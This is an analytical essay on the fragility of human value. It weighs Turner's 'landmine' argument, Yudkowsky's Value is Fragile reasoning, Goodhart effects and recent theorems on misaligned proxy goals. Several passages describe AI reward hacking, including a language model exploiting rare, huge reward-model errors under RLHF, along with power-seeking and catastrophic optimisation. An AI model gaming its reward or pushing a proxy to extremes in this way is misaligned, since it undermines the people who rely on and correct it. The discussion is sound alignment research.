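Human value is more robust if people can usually make do with less of one good or replace it with another. Diminishing returns also reduce the harm from partial losses. Suppose total value is the product of the values of ten goods, and the value of each good grows with the square root of its supply. If every good is at 90% of its ideal supply, total value is 59% of the ideal, compared with 35% without diminishing returns. Even a good at 1% of its ideal supply contributes a factor of 0.1. But the square root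 of zero is zero, so the complete loss of one good still reduces total value to zero.

Substitution can help in that case. Economists have a standard formula for goods that can partly replace one another:

V = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here xᵢ is the score for good i, and ρ sets how easily one good can replace another. If ρ is 1, the formula is a simple average. As ρ approaches 0, it approaches the tenth root of the product in the case of ten goods. Suppose nine goods are at 1 and the tenth falls:

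| Ease of substitution | Tenth good falls to 0.1 | Tenth good falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| ρ approaches 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| ρ = −1 | 0.53 | 0 |

Human goods probably do not all have the same ρ. Someone who can no longer hear music may still enjoy paintings and the company of friends, and few would call her life worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone whose life goes well in every way except that she has chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that her wellbeing might be closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. If so, a single problem can remove much of a life's value, but a typical life is still worth a good deal. Happiness and the other goods may therefore be hard to substitute for one another, but the example does not imply that losing any one of them reduces the total to zero.

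It is much harder to think of a substitute for consciousness. If nobody in a future is aware of anything, on most views it doesn't matter how much art or knowledge that future contains. A plausible formula might multiply a few essential conditions like this one by a combination of all the other goods, in which losing one good does less damage. Suppose consciousness is the only essential condition, and nine other goods combine with ρ = 0.5. Losing one of the nine everywhere would leave about 79% of the value, but losing consciousness everywhere would leave none. With a formula like this, how fragile human value is to a shared error would depend mostly on how many goods are as essential as consciousness.

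## Preferences about the past

People with enough power can restore many lost goods, but they cannot change the past. If human goals depended strongly enough on past events, a single event could permanently ruin the future, however much ability people kept. Turner's second reason for thinking human prospects are robust is that human goals seem to depend on the past in this way only rarely. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, he writes that people often care more about the universe than about its exact history, and that their preferences don't seem to contain arbitrary deontological landmines.

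A history-dependent preference is a preference about how the world came to its present state. Someone who treasures her grandmother's ring and would refuse a perfect copy has one. Such preferences are common, so Turner's argument depends on how much damage they can do.

### Learning about the past

Turner argues that if human goals contained a landmine, there would be some event that partly and permanently ruined the whole universe for people once they learned it had ever happened. He finds this unrealistic and concludes that human goals are not so delicate.

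To check whether an event would be a landmine for humans, we can imagine archaeologists proving that it happened long ago, and ask whether people would still have anything to live for. This test is useful because the date of the event makes no difference. The agent that hates tied shoes loses everything if somebody tied a shoe ten thousand years ago, and finding out only corrects its view of its prospects.

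An agent with many landmines would also have good reason to fear what it might discover about the past. If it had a hundred, each with an independent 1% chance of having gone off unnoticed, there would be a 63% chance that its universe was already worthless. People do not seem to worry about anything like this.

Martín Soto, a commenter on Turner's essay, replied that partial ruin sounds quite realistic, given how much people regret events like the Holocaust. He thought that such events and the good things people can still do count toward one total, rather than differing in kind. Past horrors may have made that total so negative, in his view, that nothing in our universe could easily outweigh them.

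Soto claims that most people's revealed preferences, the ones we infer from their choices, reflect this attitude. But we cannot infer from choices how heavily someone weighs a past event, because the event lowers the value of every option by the same amount. People's efforts to prevent another genocide are better evidence, and they suggest that Soto is right about how heavily people weigh such events.

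Soto is also right about Turner's wording. Many people will always think the universe worse for having contained the Holocaust, and if that were enough to count as a landmine, human goals would contain many landmines. However, people who learn about the Holocaust rarely conclude that nothing matters, and Soto himself says that improving the future is still worthwhile. Turner's test succeeds if it is about this more extreme reaction.

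### Costs, ceilings and landmines

Suppose that, before some event, an agent values extinction at 0, a middling future at 40, and the best future it could bring about at 100. The table shows three ways the event might change these values.

| Effect of the event | Extinction | Middling future | Best available future | Best future minus extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
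| Fixed cost of 500 | −500 | −460 | −400 | 100 |
| Lowered ceiling | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Landmine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed loss makes the history of the universe worse, but the agent's choices matter as much as before, so the loss is not a catastrophe by Turner's definition. Attainable utility, as he uses the term, excludes anything the agent gained or lost earlier, so it is still 100.

Tarsney's formula gives the same answer if its outcomes include only what happens from now on. If the outcomes are whole histories, attainable utility falls from 100 to −400. That fall is a good reason to have prevented the event, but we can infer little from it about what the agent can still do.

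An agent with an all-or-nothing goal would be worse off. If it cares only whether the universe's total value ends up above zero, a loss of 500 has the same effect as a landmine, because a total of −400 is no better to it than −500. Few people seem to have such a goal. For example, a doctor who believes the world has contained more bad than good still has reason to treat her patients.

A lowered ceiling is a catastrophe only if it falls far enough. A drop from 100 to 60 is a setback, while a drop from 100 to 1 would destroy nearly all of the agent's ability to get what it wants. A landmine always counts as a catastrophe, and it is value-specific if agents with other goals can carry on as before.

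### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Some people believe that no amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering. The past already contains a great deal of it, so on this view it might seem that no future could make history as a whole good.

But imagine someone who ranks histories first by their number of torture victims and uses other goods only to break ties. There have already been a million victims. She can choose a future with no further victims and 50 units of other goods, or a future with one further victim and 1,000 units. She prefers the first, just as she would if there had never been any torture, because the past torture, however terrible, counts equally against both futures.

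Past torture would be a landmine for her only if she thought all histories with at least one victim were equally worthless. On that view, protecting a second person would be pointless once the first had suffered, which is an odd belief for anyone who cares about torture.

Her view does cause trouble for Turner, but because of what may happen in the future, not what has already happened. If every future with people in it will include another victim, she ranks extinction above all of those futures. Turner's claim that people with energy, time and competence can build a better future would then be false by her standards. Even if people could probably abolish torture, she would have to worry about the small chance that they would fail, because in her view no amount of other goods could compensate for torture. Extinction has risks too if she counts the suffering of animals, since nobody would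 be left to help them.

*Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post written for the effective altruism movement, explores without endorsing an argument that comes closer to a real landmine. The argument is that humanity deserves extinction as a punishment for atrocities such as the Holocaust, slavery and the World Wars. Past events would then make extinction the best option. This seems unjust, because the punishment would fall mostly on people who had no part in the crimes, including the descendants of the victims. Someone who accepted the argument would still not have suffered a catastrophe in Turner's sense, because she would have a goal that people could achieve.

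### Irreplaceable people and things

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value could replace them. A person may value something as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to her, and a better substitute does not replace what she valued in either case. For example, making a new friend does not cancel the loss of an old one, even if the new friend is better company.

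Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to produce a slightly better one. Cohen thinks that this person mistreats the first statue by acting as if it mattered only as a container for aesthetic value. Suppose the old statue is worth 10, the new one 11, and the destruction counts as a further loss of 3. The exchange then makes the world worse by 2. Later sculptors cannot undo the loss of 3, but their own work can add as much value as it could have before the exchange.

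*Finding Oneself in the Other*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Cohen's essays, describes the bias as not absolute, so a large enough improvement could justify a replacement.

Nebel thinks Cohen's principle covers too much. People have no reason to preserve a sandcastle for ever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when they could have a better one. He also imagines that All Souls College, one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving, has become a Christian rock label and can now change back. Cohen's principle favours keeping the college as it is, but a conservative would surely want the original restored. The example also shows that some losses that look historical can be reversed, as long as somebody keeps the power to do so.

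Nebel discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's alternative view that people have reason to preserve valuable things that they themselves value. On this view, destroying a temple matters especially to the people attached to it, which makes the loss value-specific. Nebel's own version covers only valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, so it includes people but not statues. Death would be a catastrophe for those people given almost any goal.

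Philosophers disagree about whether these judgments require a special principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who judge acts by their outcomes can explain many of the cases by treating historical significance as a source of value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) finds that Cohen's cases do not favour his principle over standard theories of value, but it offers another case, Mirrored Histories, that does favour it for readers who share Cohen's attitude. Either way, people's preferences depend on history. An exact replica of a burnt manuscript would lack the original's historical significance, and no agent, however powerful, could give it that significance.

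In an individual's life, the closest thing to a landmine is the loss of something irreplaceable. If a father cared only about raising his daughter, her death might lower his ceiling from 100 to 5, even if he kept his health, money and skills. This would be a value-specific catastrophe, and his goal need not be bizarre. But severe grief also makes people worse at most other things, so it can be hard to tell how much of the damage is due to their goals.

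Humanity as a whole has more left to value after a loss than one person does. Everyone born before 1900 has died, and each was irreplaceable to somebody, but people alive today still have plenty to hope for.

### The story of a life

In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that a good life is not just a series of good years, because an event's place in the story of a life affects what it contributes to how good that life is. Dorsey (2015) gives the example of a man who suffers disease and disability as a child and eventually rises to the top of an advertising firm. The same successes and misfortunes in reverse order would make a less attractive life.

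If Velleman is right, later choices can change how much a past event matters. In one of his examples, a person has ten years of marital strife followed by a period of contentment. She may regard the bad decade as a dead loss or as the foundation of her later happiness. Suppose the decade is worth −10 as a dead loss but only −4 if she redeems it. She cannot change what happened in those years, but redeeming them adds 6 to the value of her life, on top of the value of the later years themselves, so in this case a bad past makes her remaining choices more important.

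*Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* argues that later improvement redeems bad events only if something connects them to the good ones. A lesson learned during a bad decade might provide that connection, but a lottery win the following year presumably would not.

The same idea allows the past to slightly reduce the most value that can still be achieved. Someone whose greatest triumph came at twenty can no longer have a life that improves steadily to the end. Redemption also requires the person to be alive to benefit, so later generations cannot redeem the Holocaust for the people it killed.

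All of these effects may be weaker than Velleman supposes. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) separates the claim that relations between different times affect the value of a life from the further claim that these relations are narrative ones. It raises doubts about the combined thesis but accepts that the stories people tell about their lives may have some connection with their good.

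### Rules about one's own acts

Turner calls his landmines deontological, after moral theories in which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. The name is a little misleading, because a rule against murder does not imply that a murder ruins the universe.

Suppose a woman could prevent five murders by committing one. A strict deontologist would say that she must refuse, but could still agree that five murders are a worse outcome than one. If a single murder made the universe worthless, one murder and five would be equally bad outcomes. She would have no reason to avoid murder at all, since the first murder in history would already have made the universe worthless.

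Rules also still apply after someone breaks them. A man who lied yesterday should still tell the truth today. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro similarly holds that an AI system counts as morally aligned only if its principles can assess any act it might perform, in any context. (He doubts that deontological principles would make such a system especially safe.) A goal with a landmine fails this requirement once the landmine has gone off, because every remaining act scores the same.

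Carelessly writing a rule as a utility function can nevertheless create a landmine. If a programmer gives a score of zero to every history in which an agent has told a lie, the agent has no reason to be honest after its first lie. Subtracting ten points for each lie would solve this problem, since every further lie would lower the score. But the agent would then tell one lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow, which strict deontologists also reject. Their rule applies directly to the act a person is considering, so it is hard to express as a score for the whole history of the world.

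### Goals about histories

These cases suggest that human preferences about the past rarely act as landmines, but the definition of an objective catastrophe covers many possible goals, including very strange ones. In 2021, Turner studied how the usefulness of staying alive and in control depends on whether goals are about states or histories.

A utility function over states scores the condition of the world, such as how many red cubes it contains. A utility function over observation histories scores the agent's entire sequence of observations, so it can penalise an agent for having once seen somebody tie a shoe. A utility function over action-observation histories also depends on the agent's actions, even if they didn't affect its observations.

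In Turner's example, an agent watches an image of black and white pixels for 50 steps and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning its later actions no longer affect what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it stays in control. Turner counts how many shuffled versions of a goal favour each choice, as he and his colleagues do in their proof. The table gives the results for an image with four pixels, excluding ties.

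| What the goal scores | Possible outcomes after "death" | Possible outcomes if the agent keeps control | Shuffled goals that favour keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 16 | 16 in 17 |
| Observation histories | 1 | about 3 × 10²⁹ | all but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Action-observation histories | about 3 × 10²⁹ | about 3 × 10²⁹ | half |

(Turner counts 16 final images. An agent that has to flip exactly one pixel at every step can end on only eight of them, which would change the first result to 8 in 9.)

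Caring about observation histories therefore makes instrumental convergence much stronger. The dead agent can see only one sequence of images, whereas the living agent can choose from an enormous number, which almost certainly include its favourite.

When goals are defined over action-observation histories, instrumental convergence disappears. The dead agent can still press its useless buttons in as many orders as the living agent can press its working ones, and an arbitrary goal may favour any of those orders. Turner remarks that the best behaviour for such goals would tend to look like random twitching.

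The boundary between the two kinds of history depends on how the modeller describes the agent's observations. If each image also showed the agent's last action, a goal about observations could reward useless button-pressing too.

The results also assume that the agent acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli later found similar tendencies in a wider range of decision-makers, including some that choose partly at random. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how much such theorems reveal about existential risk from AI. In a 2023 note added to his 2021 work, Turner called it correct in its narrow technical claims but irrelevant in practice to making AI safe, because real training does not give systems reward functions as goals. These doubts affect predictions about AI systems more than the classification of catastrophes.

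Random goals about observation histories almost never contain landmines, even though they can depend on every detail of the past. Suppose each history has an independent score, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and an event leaves only 1,000 histories available. The chance that all of them score below 0.9 is less than one in 10⁴⁵. For an event to be a landmine, every history that contains it must score badly for the same reason, which rarely happens when scores are independent. Human goals could still contain landmines, because a simple rule, such as a ban on tied shoes, easily creates one. Evidence about human goals has to come from cases like the Holocaust and the death of a child.

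Goals about action-observation histories are a more serious problem for the idea of an objective catastrophe. If we gave all such goals equal weight, an event that deprived an agent of control would harm no more of them than an event that guaranteed its control. Someone who cares only about the order in which she raises her hands loses nothing by being locked in a cell. An asteroid that kills everyone would still count as an objective catastrophe, because dead people cannot press buttons, as the dead agent in Turner's example can.

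Turner's claim that most human catastrophes are objective therefore assumes that the relevant goals mainly concern what happens in the world. This seems reasonable for humans, who seldom care which movements they make apart from what those movements achieve or express. Even moral rules about a person's own acts usually concern her effects on others, since she cannot keep a promise or save a life by pressing buttons that do nothing. If we set aside goals about useless movements, agents who care about history have more reason to fear losing control, because losing control rules out many of the histories they might have wanted.

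## The argument that value is fragile

Past events seldom ruin the future for people whose goals stay the same. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky considers what would happen if slightly different goals shaped the future. The essay contains enough to reconstruct the main steps of his argument, though he does not set it out formally and remarks that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts for the blog Overcoming Bias.

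### The steps

1. Human value has many parts, including standards for judging and revising the other parts, which Yudkowsky calls metamorals.
2. People have these values because of accidents of evolution. Natural selection favoured drives that helped their ancestors reproduce, and people now want the objects of those drives for their own sake.
3. A powerful mind with a different origin would probably lack many of these values and would have no reason to adopt them.
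4. Valuable things come about because an agent that values them works to produce them.
5. There is more than one part of human value whose absence from an otherwise human goal would make the resulting future almost worthless.
6. So a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human value.

Steps 1 to 4 suggest that an agent with an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, would produce a worthless future. Yudkowsky needs step 5 to reach the same conclusion about an agent whose goal is nearly human.

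Step 2 explains why human values are so particular. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and biologists worked out many of the causes of reproductive success only in the last hundred years. So our ancestors could hardly have aimed at spreading their genes. They had separate desires for food, sex, company and so on, whose details depended on what happened to help them reproduce at the time.

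People often object to step 3 that a superintelligence would notice that paperclips are pointless and change its goal. Yudkowsky replies that a change counts as an improvement only by some standard, and the human standard exists only in human brains. A paperclip maximiser would judge the change by its effect on the number of paperclips. In another passage, quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct a false belief, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training examples and goes wrong elsewhere. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of parts with no clearly separate goal, so what they end up wanting will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. Step 3 would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind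 would discover and act on.

Human values are an exception to step 4, because nothing wanted friendship to exist before evolution produced animals that cared about it. Yudkowsky calls evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous" for this reason. The step is more plausible when a powerful agent is using every available resource for its own goal. Something valuable could then survive as a by-product only if the agent had nothing to gain by removing it.

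### Contact with reality and consciousness

Besides boredom, Yudkowsky gives two other examples in support of step 5. In one, a mind wants all the feelings humans enjoy most but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky compares it to an experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people convincing illusions of a good life. He thinks its future would be dull, but would be good if the mind also wanted the feelings to be true.

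Hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, would say that such a future lacks nothing, and Carlsmith has friends who hold views like this. Even someone who cares a lot about contact with reality might think a universe full of happy, deluded minds had a lot of value. The example supports step 5 only if contact with reality is so essential that no amount of happiness can make up for its absence.

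Yudkowsky's example about consciousness is more convincing, because consciousness is so hard to replace. In this example, an agent has every human value except that it places no value on subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

However, he admits that he does not know whether such an agent is possible. If only conscious minds could make discoveries, an agent that wanted discoveries would have to create conscious minds, even if its goal did not mention consciousness. Leaving consciousness out of the goal would remove it from the future only if unconscious machinery could do the same work with no more resources.

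Yudkowsky does not think that every omission would be fatal, but his claims extend beyond omissions. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and claims that the value an AI creates from it "falls off rapidly" as the definition mutates. Whether such mutations count as small errors is disputed. Examples about boredom or consciousness cannot settle what random changes would do, so the claim needs a more general argument.

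### Extremal Goodhart

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once somebody makes it a target. Extremal Goodhart is the version in which a proxy goal tracks the intended goal in ordinary cases but stops tracking it under extreme optimisation. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument from extremal Goodhart to value fragility roughly as follows:

1. Among a limited range of options, the proxy and the true goal are correlated.
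2. An extreme optimiser searches a much larger range.
3. The correlation breaks down in the larger range, so the highest possible proxy score is no evidence of true value.
4. We should therefore expect the proxy's favourite option to have the average true value of the whole range.
5. A random arrangement of the universe's matter and energy is worth almost nothing.

Carlsmith also quotes a comparison by the writer Scott Alexander based on the train network around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all go the same way. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. Someone who had only travelled the shared section might not realise she was on the wrong train.

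Carlsmith warns that the argument is not "airtight" and needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. Searching a larger range of options does not guarantee a breakdown, because two goals might continue to agree well enough. Step 4 can also be too optimistic, because the option that scores highest on the proxy may be worse than a random one.

### Two goods and one budget

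Suppose an agent divides a budget of 1 between two goods, a and b, and its proxy counts only a. It will spend the whole budget on a.

If the true value is √a + √b, the best division is half each, which gives about 1.414. The agent's choice gives 1, so it loses 29% of the possible value. If the true value is a × b, half each is still best and gives 0.25. The agent's choice gives 0, so it loses all of the possible value.

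If the true value is a × b, spending more on a increases it until a takes up half the budget. People who had only seen budgets with less than half spent on a would find that the proxy always ranked those budgets correctly, and they would have no evidence that the budget it ranks highest is worthless.

We can also vary how hard the agent optimises by changing how many random divisions it looks at before it picks the one with the most a. The table gives the average result as a share of the best possible value.

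| Random divisions to choose from | True value √a + √b | True value a × b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 86% | 30% |
| 100 | 77% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 0.4% |
| No limit | 71% | 0% |

In both columns the optimiser does worse than a random choice, because more of one good leaves less of the budget for the other. So extremal Goodhart can lead to a worse than average outcome, and whether that outcome is worthless depends on the shape of the true goal.

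### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about objectives that omit things people care about. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. A robot has a proxy that counts only some of these attributes. Every attribute uses up some of a limited capacity, so the robot cannot increase them all indefinitely. It keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible, or forever if the proxy has no maximum.

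If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use what that frees to increase an attribute it counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this need not be a bad outcome. In the budget example, the minimum for b is zero, which removes 29% of the value under one formula and all of it under the other.

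Their main theorem shows that, under two assumptions, a robot optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value below any given level, regardless of the world's starting state or how the robot optimises. The first assumption is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The second, roughly, is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the second assumption fails, a robot can optimise at least one incomplete proxy indefinitely while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

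Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this also happens when true value is a sum rather than a product, if the gain from each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. For example, let true value be 2 − e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, where a and b must still add up to 1. Suppose the robot can push b below zero to get more a, perhaps by making people miserable to produce more goods. The best possible value is 0.79, when a and b are both 0.5.

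| Lowest possible b | Resulting a | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.85 |
| −3 | 4 | −18 |
| −10 | 11 | −22,024 |

Turner suggests that human value is roughly additive. But additivity would offer little protection against an agent that sacrifices the same good everywhere if that good's contribution to the total can fall far below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration is much milder than their theorem. A company runs a system that recommends content, and cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of the squares of these attributes cannot exceed 100. When the proxy counts only two of the four, true value rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two the company picks. The best possible total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. Maximising the sum of two attributes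 gives 7.07 for each of them and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. The loss is again 29%, because under this limit the system gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero.

The result also changes if people can restrict or correct the robot. If the robot can keep every omitted attribute at its present level, people can give it a proxy that increases only when there is a real gain. This condition is demanding because it requires protecting a long list of attributes that haven't been written down.

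Alternatively, people can replace the proxy as the world changes. This doesn't help if the robot may destroy much of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and people should then switch it off immediately. But if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, people can choose a proxy that counts the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each requires, and update it before it becomes harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step then improves the world, until the most important attributes matter equally. If people also protect the omitted attributes, the updates lead to the best possible state. The disaster in their theorem therefore depends on the proxy staying fixed.

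### Proxies that include everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that proxies can also go wrong by simplifying human values without omitting any attribute. They therefore study agents that want more of everything people want but make different trade-offs. Such an agent always ends up on the frontier where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. But Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible states are bounded, every point on that frontier is some such agent's favourite, and the frontier may include very bad points. In their example, a restaurant's AI cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but one possible version of it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

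In the two-good budget, an agent with the proxy 0.51a + 0.49b cares about both goods almost equally, but it still spends everything on a, because each unit it moves from b to a raises the proxy by 0.02. If the true value is a × b, the result is worth zero. An agent with the proxy a^0.6 × b^0.4 has less accurate weights, but it spends 0.6 on a and 0.4 on b, which achieves 96% of the best value. Accurate weights matter less here than knowing that neither good can replace the other.

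Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with human values about nearly every state of the world. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one train turning, depending on which one, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The AI agrees about the three safe settings but gives the crash a value of 1, so it crashes the trains.

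In a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, one such error is enough. If people regard some states as perfect, a proxy must generally be wrong about all of those states and at least one other to guarantee that every way of optimising it ends in the worst state. With 10 perfect states out of 1,000, that means at least 11 errors. With fewer errors, an agent could still be indifferent between a perfect state and the worst one.

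In a continuous world, a proxy can agree with human values as closely as one likes, across as large a share of states as one likes, and still lead to the worst state. The proof adds a very narrow spike to the proxy at the state people like least. A strong enough optimiser will find the spike, even though a test that samples states at random will probably miss it.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues concede that the spiked proxy is unnatural. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, we would need to know how likely a training process is to produce each proxy. We could assume that training favours simple functions, but Cross and colleagues point out that the answer would then depend, in effect, on which programming language we use to measure simplicity. Their results are a good reason not to treat a high test score as a guarantee,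 but they don't support Yudkowsky's claim that a future without human values will be dull "with very high probability".

Valuing a means for its own sake is a less contrived error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a common state worth 0, an instrumental goal worth −1 and a terminal goal worth some large number M. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in the common state. If M is 100 and that time is 1,000 steps, an agent that keeps reaching the terminal goal averages about 0.1 per step. If its proxy mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, the agent earns more proxy reward by staying there for ever, and its true average is −1. Although the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of M, it is fifty times the highest true average the agent could achieve.

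If we treat reproduction as evolution's goal, evolution made the same error when it gave humans desires for things that had only been useful as means to that goal. This is some reason to expect similar errors from other training processes, though we can't infer from it how much value they would destroy.

### Rare but enormous errors

Another approach is to treat the proxy score as true value plus a random error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome depends on how often the error is extremely large. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

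Suppose true value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, which has light tails. Options with a proxy score of 10 then have an average true value of 5, and options with a score of 100 have an average of 50. More optimisation brings more true value, even though half of the score is error. Now suppose the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. The average true value is then about 0.4 for options with a proxy score of 10, and only about 0.04 for those with a score of 100. A very high score is nearly always due to a huge error, so it gives almost no information about true value. Step 4 of Carlsmith's reconstruction is correct in this case.

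Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model fitted to human judgements. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model's behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. The language model could raise its average score by 10 by producing an output that the reward model overrates by 1,000 one time in 100, or by a million one time in 100,000. The rarer the output, the less the language model's overall behaviour changes, so it can get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small penalty while being no more useful than before.

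Light tails prevent this problem only under further assumptions. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value can then grow without limit under the penalty, provided that it has no upper bound and the error is independent of it. To show why independence matters, they give an example with normal errors that average zero at every level of true value. The errors are large for mediocre options and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre options with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of the top scorers tends to 0. By their own formulas it tends to 1, the upper edge of the mediocre range, but either way it stops growing.)

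Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards and found nothing that a language model could exploit. This is mildly reassuring about those models, which are small by current standards. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. Other researchers had found that optimising a reward model too hard made results worse, and this could be because the errors depend on true value.

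### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go further in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, arguing that under natural conditions, almost any fixed goal about outcomes will lead a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe.

Marklund and colleagues begin by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would do everything in its power to achieve that goal, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two cases.

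Staying above the threshold requires a goal with enough information about what the agent's designer wants. A k-bit message can convey at most k bits of information, and Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe goal would need impractically many bits. They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, much as mild selection in the budget example does less damage than unlimited optimisation.

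They have in mind scenarios in which most outcomes are worth close to nothing, which is also step 5 of Carlsmith's reconstruction. Yudkowsky would accept this, and it seems plausible for random arrangements of matter, but it is less obvious for outcomes that an agent with a roughly human goal would choose. Their argument also does not cover goals that evaluate actions directly, such as imitating what a human would do. They say it covers any objective that today's industrial methods produce, but it predicts an AI's behaviour only if the AI maximises such an objective, which Turner doubts.

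### What the argument has to assume

A slightly wrong goal can be disastrous only if it is badly wrong about the value of some outcome. Suppose an agent chooses the outcome that a proxy ranks highest, and the proxy never differs from true value by more than ε. The proxy can overstate the value of the chosen outcome by at most ε and understate the value of the best outcome by at most ε, so the agent loses at most 2ε of true value. On a scale from 0 to 1, errors of up to 0.05 lead to a loss of at most 0.1, however powerful the agent is.

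Defenders of value fragility therefore need to show that goals that look nearly right usually contain a large error somewhere. A goal that omits consciousness contains such an error, because a universe of unconscious machines may satisfy it as well as the best human future would. High average accuracy is compatible with such errors but doesn't make them probable.

The agent must also search hard enough to find the outcome it is wrong about and be able to bring it about, and there must be no one who can correct its goal in time. These conditions depend on how people build and govern powerful agents, so they could hold for one system but not another.

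Finally, the missing good must be either irreplaceable or able to fall far below zero, and pursuing the remaining goods must not produce it anyway. Omitting a good that meets none of these conditions can still reduce the future's value. Losing 29% of that value would be an enormous loss, but would leave much more than "almost nothing of worth".

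## Which errors in values matter, and how much

In each of Yudkowsky's examples, a slightly wrong goal leaves out a whole value. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, doubts that real AI systems will go wrong in this way. The examples imagine somebody writing down what people want and forgetting boredom or consciousness, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. But developers who want a machine to make faces train it on photographs, and the results look like faces most of the time. Grace suspects that learned values would also be off in milder ways. A future shaped by them might still be a utopia, though not the best one people could have designed.

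In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace admitted to Filan, who was interviewing her, that some machine-made faces were "melting and green", but she expected them to improve. She also described human goals as a cloud rather than a point. If an AI built to share your goals ends up closer to them than your neighbour is, its values may be no more dangerous to you than your neighbour's, although the AI might be much more powerful.

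A weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser would look for whatever scored highest as a face. One of Grace's readers suggested finding the image that most strongly triggers a cat classifier and checking whether it looks like a cat. When researchers adjust an image only to make parts of a network respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. So a network can recognise ordinary cats very well and still give its highest score to something that no person would call a cat.

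Grace also objects that the usual argument assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its first values forever. If people can keep modifying and replacing AI systems, the outcome depends on how strongly the errors push towards a bad future and how fast people can correct them. Companies and political processes already have goals that differ from most people's, but laws and social pressure restrain them. A reader replied that these restraints work largely because no existing actor is much more powerful than the rest.

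### Sensitivity to what?

Turner thinks Grace and her critics were partly arguing about different claims. On his account, value fragility is how much worse the future becomes, by human standards, when the goals that shape it change. It has no definite size until somebody specifies which changes to consider and the dynamics, his term for what happens between the change and the outcome.

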